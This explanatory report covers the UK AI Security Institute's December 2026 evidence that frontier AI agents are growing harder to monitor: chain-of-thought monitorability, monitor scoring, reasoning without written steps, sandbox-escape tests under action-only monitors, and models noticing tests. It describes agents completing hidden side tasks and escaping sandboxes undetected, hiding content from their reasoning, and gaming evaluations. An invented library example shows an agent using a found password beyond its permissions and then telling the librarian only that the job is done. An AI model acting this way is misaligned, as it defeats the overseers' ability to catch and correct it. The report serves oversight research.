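# The UK AI Security Institute's evidence that frontier AI systems are becoming harder to monitor

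## How AI agents are monitored, and what AISI reported

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, for example to run code or browse the web. A monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reviews an agent's behaviour and raises an alarm or blocks an action when something looks wrong. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening in the newest models, some faster than it had expected.

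Agents can write and run code, browse the internet and work with other agents, and developers also use them to speed up AI development. Their high-stakes uses include critical national infrastructure, AI safety research and financial services, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will do only what they intended. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, for example, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the testing, though no real-world harm followed (AISI, 2026). The security changes described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) include monitoring tests in real time. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026)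 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

### What a monitor sees and what it can do

An AI agent leaves two records as it works. One is its actions, which include the commands it sends to its tools, what the tools return, and its final answer. The other is its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor. An action-only monitor gets just the actions. A monitor restricted to the chain of thought gets just the reasoning, and is mostly useful for finding out how informative that text is on its own. The third kind gets everything, and is the one OpenAI generally uses in practice.

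In an invented example, a public library asks an agent to merge duplicate records in its membership database. The agent's account can edit the members table but only read the loans table. Some duplicates can't be merged because old loans still point to the records that need to be deleted. So the agent opens a settings file, finds the password of a maintenance account, logs in with it, moves the loans and finishes the merge. In its final message, the agent tells the librarian that all the duplicates are gone.

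An action-only monitor is shown the opened file, the second login and the change to the loans table. If it is also told what the agent's account was for, that should be enough for it to raise an alarm. But each step could have an innocent explanation. Agents routinely open settings files, and the librarian might have approved the maintenance account. If the agent had put the login and the edits in one long script, the monitor would also have to work out what the script does before it could flag it.

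A monitor that reads only the chain of thought might find a line such as "my account can't write to loans, but the maintenance login is in the settings file, so I'll use that." That would make it fairly clear that the agent knew it was exceeding its permissions. But the monitor might instead find only "fixing the remaining rows now", which doesn't show whether the agent did anything wrong. A monitor that also sees the agent's commands can check them against the stated plan, and can treat vague reasoning next to an unexplained login as suspicious.

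The system around the monitor determines what happens after an alarm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) says the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds rolling the action back and resampling, which means having the model produce its next step again. In the library, the software could refuse the second login, restore the loans table, or hold the job until a librarian has looked at it.

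Blocking only works if the monitor is fast enough. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked actions after they happened, and checking them beforehand was a possible later improvement. Over five months it covered tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level. Human teams reviewed the moderate alerts. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system OpenAI had by October 2026. It starts with activation probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal computations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Monitors can therefore use more than text, but most of the evidence in AISI's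 December report concerns actions and chains of thought.

### What "monitorability" means

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report of 2 December, calls an agent "monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable". AISI's primer of the same day defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. Both definitions cover unintentional mistakes that someone would want to catch.

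OpenAI's definition is broader than AISI's. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions", and harm is just one of the aspects a monitor might look for. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, keeps that wording. In the library example, AISI's definition covers whether a monitor would catch the borrowed login. OpenAI's also covers whether a monitor could tell which rule the agent used to decide that two members were the same person, even though nobody needs to stop the agent from using that rule.

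The wider definition is useful because well-behaved models misbehave so seldom that researchers may have too few cases to measure. They can still test whether a monitor detects something neutral, such as a model's use of a particular theorem to solve a mathematics problem. Guan and colleagues hoped that results on neutral properties would also indicate how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and found some support for this in the models they tested. But the measure is indirect, and the results might not apply to a model with a reason to hide something.

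They also stress that monitorability depends on both what the agent reveals and what the monitor can understand. If an agent explains itself honestly in French and the monitor reads no French, the agent is unmonitorable for that monitor. A figure for how often an agent gets past a monitor therefore describes that particular pair, and a better monitor might lower it without any change in the agent.

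False alarms complicate matters further. A monitor that flags every action catches all misbehaviour and is useless for most purposes, so a catch rate means little by itself. To deal with this, Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property in question that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, one that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores about 0.98. More familiar measures, such as accuracy, depend on how common the behaviour is, so they could make two models look different in monitorability when the only difference is that one misbehaves more often.

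How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful when the model can easily try again. But a librarian who had to approve every tenth command would probably turn the monitor off.

For monitoring, it is enough that the chain of thought reliably contains what the monitor is meant to detect. None of these definitions requires the chain of thought to be a complete account of how the model reached its decision. Researchers call that stricter property faithfulness, and experiments have often found that chains of thought lack it.

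### Why written reasoning is informative

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers from AISI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gave two reasons why a model's chain of thought might reveal misbehaviour. The model may need to write its reasoning down, and it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

Current models need to write out long chains of reasoning because of how they are built. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which handle text in small pieces called tokens and send each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it back in. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a row a model can take without writing, and any longer chain of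 steps has to pass through the text at some point. The chain of thought serves as working memory, much as paper does in long division.

This shows that models working on hard problems must put part of their reasoning in the text, though possibly in a form that nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues also observed that models learn language from enormous amounts of human writing, and so far have tended to use words in their reasoning roughly as people do. They combined the two points as the "externalized reasoning property": on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there.

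They acknowledged that even on a hard task, the written reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model, and that some harmful acts need little reasoning. The library agent, for example, only had to notice a password in a settings file and use it, which a capable model could probably do without writing a word about it. The argument from need is strongest for sabotage that takes long planning and has to avoid detection. They thought it likely, but did not claim to have shown, that many of the most severe risks are of this sort.

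For easier acts, a monitor has to rely on the model's habit of writing down its intentions. Models often do this openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues trace this habit to how developers train reasoning models. The standard reinforcement learning method rewards a model for a correct final result and does not grade the reasoning that led to it. A model may therefore learn to keep a bad intention out of its answers, where trainers penalise it, without learning to keep it out of its chain of thought.

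Researchers could not say how much of the early success of chain-of-thought monitoring came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much came from habit. This matters because the habit might disappear once a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning, or once training favours shorter reasoning. The need should last longer, but it shrinks as models get better at working things out internally.

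Reading the chain of thought fairly clearly helps a monitor, at least in the models Guan and colleagues tested. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and it did significantly better when it saw only the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. Access to everything worked better still, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor than short ones. They found monitorability "generally quite low" with actions alone or with very short reasoning. An action-only monitor is therefore a weak fallback if the chain of thought stops being informative, though a better monitor could narrow the gap.

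Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' chains of thought "fragile" and named several ways it could be lost. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English. Developers might train the chain of thought directly to make it shorter or more presentable, and so teach models to leave things out. Training on the final answers could also change the reasoning that precedes them. New architectures might let models reason at length in their internal state without producing text. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

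In 2025 this was a warning about what might happen, and others repeated it over the following months. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed easy-to-run measures of two aspects, legibility and coverage, on the grounds that developers cannot preserve monitorability without measuring it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, repeated the warning and named commercial as well as technical pressures that could remove this way of seeing a model's reasoning. It also allows that training the chain of thought might be worth the loss of monitorability if it makes models safer in other ways. In May 2026 AISI published a forecast of how oversight was likely to erode, and then began to track the relevant properties in the models it tested.

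### The report of 2 December 2026

The British government set up AISI in 2023, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It calls itself the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Much of the December evidence comes from pre-deployment testing, in which a developer gives AISI access to a model before releasing it publicly.

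AISI published a technical report, a blog post and a primer on the same day. The technical report is by Jordan Taylor, Nix Goldowsky-Dill, Thomas Read, Satvik Golechha, Rogan Inglis, Ed Fage, Marie Buhl and Joseph Bloom. Bloom also co-wrote the July 2025 paper. The blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), presents the findings for a wider audience, alongside what others have reported. The primer explains the basic ideas.

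Taylor and colleagues write that "many" of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected, while the blog post says "several". Both statements describe these properties as observed in tests, and do not measure how much misbehaviour now gets past the monitors that companies run on their own agents. In its account of the report, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技) says that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

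The same account describes four things that AISI examined:

- Unwritten reasoning: AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps, to find out how difficult a problem they could manage.
- Control over the chain of thought: it told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning text and checked whether they could obey.
- Escape from a simulated sandbox: it had models try to get out of an isolated environment, one that restricts what they can reach and do, while an action-only monitor watched for the attempt.
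- Awareness of tests and monitors: it looked at whether models recognised that they might be in a test or under observation, and whether their behaviour changed as a result.

A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning has less need for a chain of thought, and one that can control its chain of thought can affect what appears there when it does write. Measuring these two abilities doesn't directly test whether a monitor would catch anything, and OpenAI, which studies both in its own models, calls them imperfect proxies for monitorability. The sandbox experiment is a more direct test because it uses a real monitor and counts what gets past it, but that monitor never sees the model's reasoning. Test awareness affects how to interpret all the other results, because a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test may also be easier or harder to catch in ordinary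 use than it was in AISI's experiments.

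## What experts predicted in May 2026

On 21 May 2026, a little over six months before publishing its test results, AISI announced *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It examines how people oversee AI systems today and forecasts how that oversight could get worse. The report uses "oversight" to mean the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties, whether by auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use or investigating an incident afterwards. Its forecast therefore covers more than the monitors that AISI tested later in the year.

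### How AISI made the forecast

The team interviewed 25 experts from frontier AI developers, government, NGOs and academia, reviewed the literature and added its own analysis. It concluded that current oversight depends on properties that today's AI systems happen to have but later ones may lack, and described more than twenty ways those properties could weaken. Each one is uncertain, but the team thought that together they meant oversight would probably decline unless somebody intervened. It also thought newer methods were not mature enough to make up for the decline.

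Jordan Taylor, the lead author, explained the ratings in a summary on the forum LessWrong. AISI rated each pathway's severity, from low to extremely high, by how badly it would damage the kind of oversight it affects. It also rated each pathway's likelihood on a scale from British intelligence analysis. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the pathway reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The ratings are AISI's own judgements, informed by the interviews, and not a poll of the 25 experts. Some of the experts may not endorse the recommendations either.

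The report covers five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations and circuits, its memory, and training that makes it more honest. Activations might one day serve as a backstop, but the techniques for reading them, apart from simple probes, are still experimental.

Memory matters because current systems keep notes and communicate with each other in text, which people can read. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, or keep updating their own weights between sessions. Honesty training includes teaching a model to confess when it has misbehaved. Most of this work is at an early stage, but many of the experts thought that with enough effort it could become central to oversight as models need written reasoning less.

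### The chain of thought

Taylor and colleagues considered the chain of thought the most informative signal for monitoring. It helps monitors catch reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, and it can show that a model is behaving differently because it suspects a test. METR found that access to the chain of thought raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

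All this relies on models doing their complex reasoning in readable text. They could come to need that text less as they get better at reasoning in a single pass through their layers, and a new architecture could suddenly remove the need for it.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to put numbers on the risk from new architectures. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and it built on an idea from researchers at Google DeepMind. The measure is the longest chain of computing steps a system can carry out without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer it is roughly:

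depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, the text length is in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. The depth stays at 8,600 however many tokens the model writes within that length, because each written token ends one unreadable chain and starts another. If the model instead passed its internal state directly from one step to the next, 1,000 steps would have a depth of 8.6 million.

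Redwood Research found no open-source text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown little in recent years. Making ordinary transformers bigger therefore adds fairly little depth, while a switch to internal reasoning could add a great deal. Depth is only an upper limit on how much a model could work out unseen. It doesn't measure how well the model uses that capacity, and it doesn't account for some kinds of training that make the written reasoning harder to read.

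Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers preserve the chain of thought by keeping reasoning in text where possible and by not training on the most informative and fragile evidence. Training on the reasoning can teach a model to stop writing down a bad intention that it still has, so developers need other evidence to tell whether the intention is gone. The report therefore recommended holding back sources of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones developers train on.

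In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can get comparable insight from a model's internals. "All else equal" leaves open what a developer should do if a less readable design performs much better.

### Behaviour, in use and in tests

Monitors use an agent's behaviour at work as evidence, and auditors do the same with a model's behaviour in tests before its release.

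An action-only monitor relies on harmful actions looking harmful. Deleting a company's backups looks harmful, but the library agent that borrowed a maintenance login is harder to judge because it might have had a legitimate reason to use it. Taylor and colleagues called action-only monitoring a floor for oversight, useful where harmful actions are obviously incriminating but not sufficient on its own. They expected agents to work more autonomously and in more complex environments, which would probably give a monitor more steps to check and more innocent explanations to rule out.

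Jordan Taylor went further in a personal comment, writing that deliberate misbehaviour by today's models usually gets caught, but that researchers may be "playing on easy-mode". In Taylor's view, the main problem is that as models become more capable in general, they get better at subverting oversight and recognising their situation, and they take on tasks that people find harder to follow.

The proposed remedies are for developers to combine several kinds of monitoring and keep logs good enough to reproduce an incident, and for researchers to work on AI control, which means designing safeguards that hold up even if the model tries to get around them. AISI thought that existing techniques would probably have prevented some past oversight failures, so part of the problem was that developers had not used them.

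Pre-release tests rely on models behaving as they would in real use. A model undermines these tests if it recognises them and changes its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation gaming. AISI thought this already threatened the validity of some alignment audits, and Taylor cited the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The same abilities could let a model game its training by behaving well while trainers are watching and keeping the tendencies they meant to remove. AISI suggested making tests more like real use.

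### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed about whether models will come to reason in internal states instead of text, which researchers call latent reasoning or "neuralese". AISI wrote that this shift would remove one of the strongest current sources of oversight. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives arguments on both sides, though not those of AISI's interviewees. One reason to expect the shift is that turning an internal state into a word discards most of its information. It would also be odd if symbols for human speech were the best language for a machine. But forcing everything through words may help the layers specialise, since the early ones don't have to handle all the information left over from the previous step.

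Text-based transformers also train more efficiently because they can learn from every position in a document at once. This puts latent reasoning at a heavy disadvantage while initial training on huge amounts of text uses most of the computing power, but the disadvantage shrinks as companies put more into later training. Part of the dispute therefore depends on companies' training budgets and unpublished designs, which their staff know more about than outsiders do.

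OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 has made the question more pressing. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for the model, as quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Redwood Research called the cause unclear but thought the public evidence was consistent with an architectural change having contributed significantly. That's some reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

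A second dispute was about honeypots, which are controlled scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. If testers give the library agent a forbidden password and it doesn't use it, it may be respecting the rule, or it may have recognised the test. If it does use the password, it may be willing to break rules in real work, or it may be treating an obviously artificial scene as a game. AISI says the correct interpretation determines how much developers can rely on alignment tests when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. Better evidence on whether models recognise tests would help testers interpret the first result, but perhaps help less with the second.

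Many experts were hopeful about honesty training, but a model might learn to confess its mistakes in training exercises and still hide them in real use. This could happen because the training was too narrow or because the model can tell the two settings apart. Success on similar exercises therefore wouldn't show much about whether the model would be honest in situations the training didn't cover.

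The experts also disagreed about whether action monitoring and control would be enough to prevent harm. If they aren't, developers can't rely on them to safely deploy a model whose aims they don't fully trust, and need stronger evidence beforehand that the model is aligned. Taylor's summary also lists a dispute over how far models will come to think in concepts that people don't share, and how much that would harm oversight.

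### What AISI went on to measure

In December, Taylor and colleagues presented their tests as a follow-up to the May report. Phoenix Technology describes four tests, which the table matches to the properties at risk. The matches are interpretations, and some are closer than others.

| Property at risk | December test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models need to write out hard reasoning | Mathematics problems with no written steps | Whether planning a harmful act needs writing as much as mathematics does |
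| The written reasoning includes what a monitor needs | Instructions to leave specified content out | How often models leave things out unasked |
| Harmful actions look harmful | Sandbox escapes under an action-only monitor | Other kinds of harm, and better monitors |
| Models behave in tests as they do elsewhere | Signs that models notice tests and monitors | How much noticing changes their behaviour in ordinary use |

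The mathematics and sandbox tests follow most directly from the May report, which recommended that developers keep measuring single-pass abilities and the ability to bypass monitors, among other things. It also recommended measuring representational drift, meaning changes in a model's internal concepts during training. Phoenix Technology's account mentions no tests of drift, new memory designs or honesty training. One likely reason it mentions no drift tests is that researchers need copies of a model from different stages of training to study it, while AISI mostly tests models shortly before release.

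The tests therefore cover a handful of the twenty or more pathways. They can support the May forecast for those pathways, but they don't show that oversight as a whole is declining at any particular rate. The forecast and the tests are also not fully independent, because four of the five people who wrote the May report also wrote the December one, and they chose what to measure after deciding what was likely to weaken. That is a sensible way to set research priorities, but it makes it easier to miss properties that stayed stable or improved.

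### What "faster than we anticipated" can mean

In December Taylor and colleagues wrote that some properties were weakening "faster than we anticipated". Their surprise deserves some weight because they follow these models closely. But it's hard for outsiders to check what the team expected, because the published likelihood scale sets no dates for any pathway. Its only deadline is the full automation of AI research and development, and nobody knows when that will happen.

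The deadline also makes "faster" ambiguous. If AI progress as a whole speeds up, a property could weaken earlier than forecast but still at the level of capability the forecast implied. The team may have been surprised by AI progress in general, or by how quickly monitorability declines at a given level of capability. The second would be worse, because models would be getting harder to monitor even relative to what they can do.

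The word "some" also matters because, with more than twenty pathways, a few would probably move faster than expected and others more slowly, even if the forecast was right on average. The abstract of the December report doesn't include a count of either.

According to Phoenix Technology, the hardest mathematics problems that tested models solved without written steps before GPT-6 Astra would take a strong student about 6 minutes, and Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. These December figures show a big increase, but a reader can't tell how far it exceeded what AISI expected without knowing whether the team had expected 10 minutes by December or 30.

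Interviews were unlikely to supply that number. They are useful for identifying mechanisms, especially when the people interviewed have seen unpublished designs and training runs, and for showing where informed people disagree. However, AISI chose the 25 experts rather than sampling the field at random, and many of them have probably read the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent observations would be. Experts also cannot easily estimate how fast a plausible mechanism will take effect. They may be right that models will need written reasoning less, but have little idea whether that will take six months or five years.

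The May report asks developers to include projections in their risk assessments, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". AISI could also publish projections for its own tests, such as the probability that some model will solve 90-minute mathematics problems without written steps by the end of 2027, and then compare them with its results.

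## Which models AISI tested, and under what conditions

AISI can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees to share it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute has no legal power to compel access, and that giving it that power would take legislation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it wanted to contribute to technical standards and was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

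That goodwill seemed less certain in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had skipped the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, Kelly covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to a Politico story that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House had asked developers to hold models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

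AISI's series therefore has at least one gap, because it tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 but not Mythos 5.1. The untested model may have behaved quite differently from the other two. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* mentions an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. These figures show how much behaviour can change between versions, though a model can misbehave less without being any easier to catch.

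A developer may also share a version that differs from the one it later sells. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 explains that outside evaluators test different versions of a model, some from before it is trained to refuse harmful requests and some from after. Further training could make the final model easier or harder to monitor than the one AISI tested.

### The first test, in June 2026

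The series starts with a test of Claude Mythos 5, which AISI's Joseph Bloom called the team's first pre-deployment test of monitorability. Anthropic included AISI's summary in the system card it published on 9 June. AISI had a pre-release version of the model and could read its full chain of thought. It compared Mythos 5 with two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

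One of the two tests, ControlArena, gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and checks whether the agent can complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5 was better at this than both earlier models. Against a weak monitor that saw only its actions, it completed the side task more than 60% of the time, while the monitor's AUROC was below 60%. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 50%. A medium-capability monitor did much better but still failed in some cases. Mythos 5 could often do both tasks without writing any reasoning, though its attacks then tended to be less subtle.

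The other test measured how well the model could obey restrictions on its chain of thought, such as a ban on certain words. Mythos Preview, the oldest of the three models, succeeded 78% of the time, followed by Opus 4.8 at 30% and Mythos 5, the newest, at 64%. Control over the reasoning therefore rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 but stayed below Mythos Preview's level.

AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Both tests support this for Opus 4.8, but only ControlArena does for Mythos Preview. Anthropic, however, found Mythos 5 less capable than Mythos Preview on two other tests of hidden side tasks, SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench. With a better prompt, the rate at which Mythos 5 completed the SHADE-Arena side task undetected rose from near zero to 9.2%, but this was still not clearly higher than Mythos Preview's rate without such a prompt.

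Anthropic thought the disagreement most likely came from differences in the tasks and the monitoring. It agreed that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but judged it similar to Mythos Preview or slightly easier to monitor. Anthropic also ran some of Guan and colleagues' tests on neutral properties. Mythos 5 wrote down known solution methods about as often as other recent Claude models, although Anthropic described the model's reasoning text in general as somewhat denser and with more jargon.

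AISI attached substantial caveats to its conclusion. The tasks were simple stand-ins for real sabotage, the monitors were not the ones Anthropic uses, and the team had made only limited efforts to get the best performance from either the model or the monitors. AISI also gave Mythos 5 impossible tasks to see whether it would cheat or deceive, but drew no conclusion because it had too little time and was too concerned that the model might recognize it was being tested.

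So two competent teams tested the same model within weeks of each other and ranked it differently against its predecessor. That's a good reason not to read much into small differences between successive models, in June or in December.

### The models in the December report

Phoenix Technology's account names four models from the December tests and refers to the rest only as earlier or recent ones. It doesn't date the individual tests, so the table gives release dates where other sources supply them. "Unknown" marks a detail the account leaves out.

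| Model | Developer | Release | Pre-release version tested? | Safeguards off? | Tests the account links it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Mathematics without written steps |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Yes | Yes, in the sandbox test | Sandbox escape; awareness of tests and monitors |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Awareness of tests and monitors |
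| DERWENT (codename) | Not disclosed by AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sandbox escape |
| Earlier comparison models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mathematics without written steps; control over reasoning; sandbox escape |

AISI may have run more tests on a model than the table lists. It says its findings come from pre-deployment testing, so it probably had pre-release versions of most of the newest models, but the account confirms this only for Mythos 5.2. It is also unclear from the account whether Mythos 5 is one of the earlier models.

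DERWENT was the newest model AISI had tested. The codename suggests that the developer had not yet announced it, though AISI could have other reasons for withholding the name. Without the name, readers can't tell whether DERWENT comes from a company already in the table, and so can't tell how many developers the sandbox result covers.

The account doesn't name the models used in the test of control over reasoning. The three figures from June are still the clearest published numbers of that kind.

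### Why AISI switches safeguards off

Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but different filters for blocking harmful uses. Fable 5 is for general use, and its filters react to requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. In Anthropic's apps, those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted, and only vetted partners can use it.

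If testers left the filters on, a filter might block an attempt to break out of a restricted environment, or hand it to the older model, because such an attempt looks a lot like hacking. The score would then be a poor measure of the new model. AISI's *Incident Report* on its cyber tests gives a similar reason. AISI tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 ran in those tests without the cyber safeguards that general-release models have. According to eWeek, AISI said the setup did not reflect commercial use.

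Testing with the filters off probably matters very little for the mathematics test, since a competition problem contains nothing that filters are meant to block. It matters much more for the sandbox test, where the result shows what the model can do when only its own training and the monitor could stop it. Vetted partners get fairly similar access, but ordinary users' access would include at least one more safeguard against harm.

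Switching off the filters also doesn't stop a model from refusing. Phoenix Technology reports that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its sandbox runs, and AISI left those refusals out of the escape rate. A version from before refusal training would presumably have refused less often, and its extra attempts might have been easier or harder to catch. If AISI received such versions of some models and fully trained versions of others, refusals could explain part of any difference between them.

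Filters would reduce the number of attempts that reach a monitor, but they would probably stop the crudest ones, which are also the easiest to detect. The monitor could therefore miss a larger share of the remaining attempts, even while missing fewer in total. So a reader can't estimate rates for a public product by simply scaling down AISI's.

### How much of a trend a few models can show

To identify a trend, researchers need to measure the same thing in the same way over time. By December, Taylor and colleagues had tracked these properties for only about half a year. It is unclear from the account of their report whether the tasks, prompts and monitors stayed the same throughout.

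Test results can depend heavily on the prompt. In June AISI found that an improved prompt made Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 much better at controlling their reasoning, but did not do the same for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tried AISI's prompt at high reasoning effort, Mythos 5 gained more than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic concluded that default tests can substantially understate how well models can control their reasoning. Testers who use a default prompt on older models and an improved one on newer models will find a rise even if the newer models are no better. Using one prompt for every model may also skew the comparison, by favouring whichever model the prompt suits.

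In 2026, after the incident in its cyber testing, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of the work around the end of September. Nothing published suggests that the monitorability tests changed as a result. But if they share any infrastructure with the cyber tests, conditions may have differed somewhat between models tested in June and those tested in November.

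Joining June's ControlArena results and December's sandbox results into one trend line would also be a mistake, because a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

A single unusual model could distort the results of some tests more than others. In the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts and DERWENT in 32%, while earlier models stayed below 15%. The rise would remain without Mythos 5.2, since DERWENT's rate is more than twice that of any earlier model. The rise still depends on these two models, and the newer one did worse than the older.

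A rough calculation shows how surprising this would be if nothing were really changing. Suppose the order in which models arrived had no connection with how well they escape. With *n* earlier models, the chance that the two newest would both beat all of them is:

chance = 2 / ((*n* + 1) × (*n* + 2))

That comes to 10% with three earlier models and about 2% with nine. But the formula treats the two new models as independent. If DERWENT is a close relative of Mythos 5.2, the two count as little more than one model, and the chance rises towards 1 / (*n* + 1), which is 25% with three earlier models and 10% with nine. The calculation also ignores the size of the gap, which is large and makes luck less plausible, and it doesn't rule out a difference in test conditions. Still, the developer's name and the number of earlier models would help a reader judge how strong this result is.

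The evidence on test awareness covers models from two companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a quirk of one company's training is a less likely explanation. But the published details are a rate for one model and a quotation from the other, which can't show a trend.

The mathematics result comes closest to depending on one model, since without GPT-6 Astra the highest figure would still be about 6 minutes instead of 40. Astra's result is enough to show that such an ability now exists, but not that the rest of the field is moving the same way. OpenAI's own tests support the first point. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". If Astra's jump came from an unusual architecture, as Redwood Research thought possible, other companies' models may stay near the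 old level until those companies adopt something similar. If it came from more or better training of a familiar kind, they could catch up sooner.

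## Mathematics problems solved without written steps

AISI gave models mathematics problems and had them answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

According to Phoenix Technology, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. None of the models AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

The minutes are estimates of how long the problems would take a person, not how long Astra ran. A person with a pencil might need five minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, but a calculator that does it instantly hasn't done five minutes of thinking. Similarly, Astra's result doesn't mean that it can think privately for 40 minutes about any subject.

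### Stopping a model from writing

Reasoning models normally produce a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, so researchers testing them without one have to make sure it is absent. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how one group did this after Astra's release in September 2026. The researchers set the model's reasoning effort to low, instructed it to answer directly, and checked that it had produced no hidden reasoning tokens. It produced none in one batch of about 71,000 runs. On most of their tasks, the whole answer was a single token.

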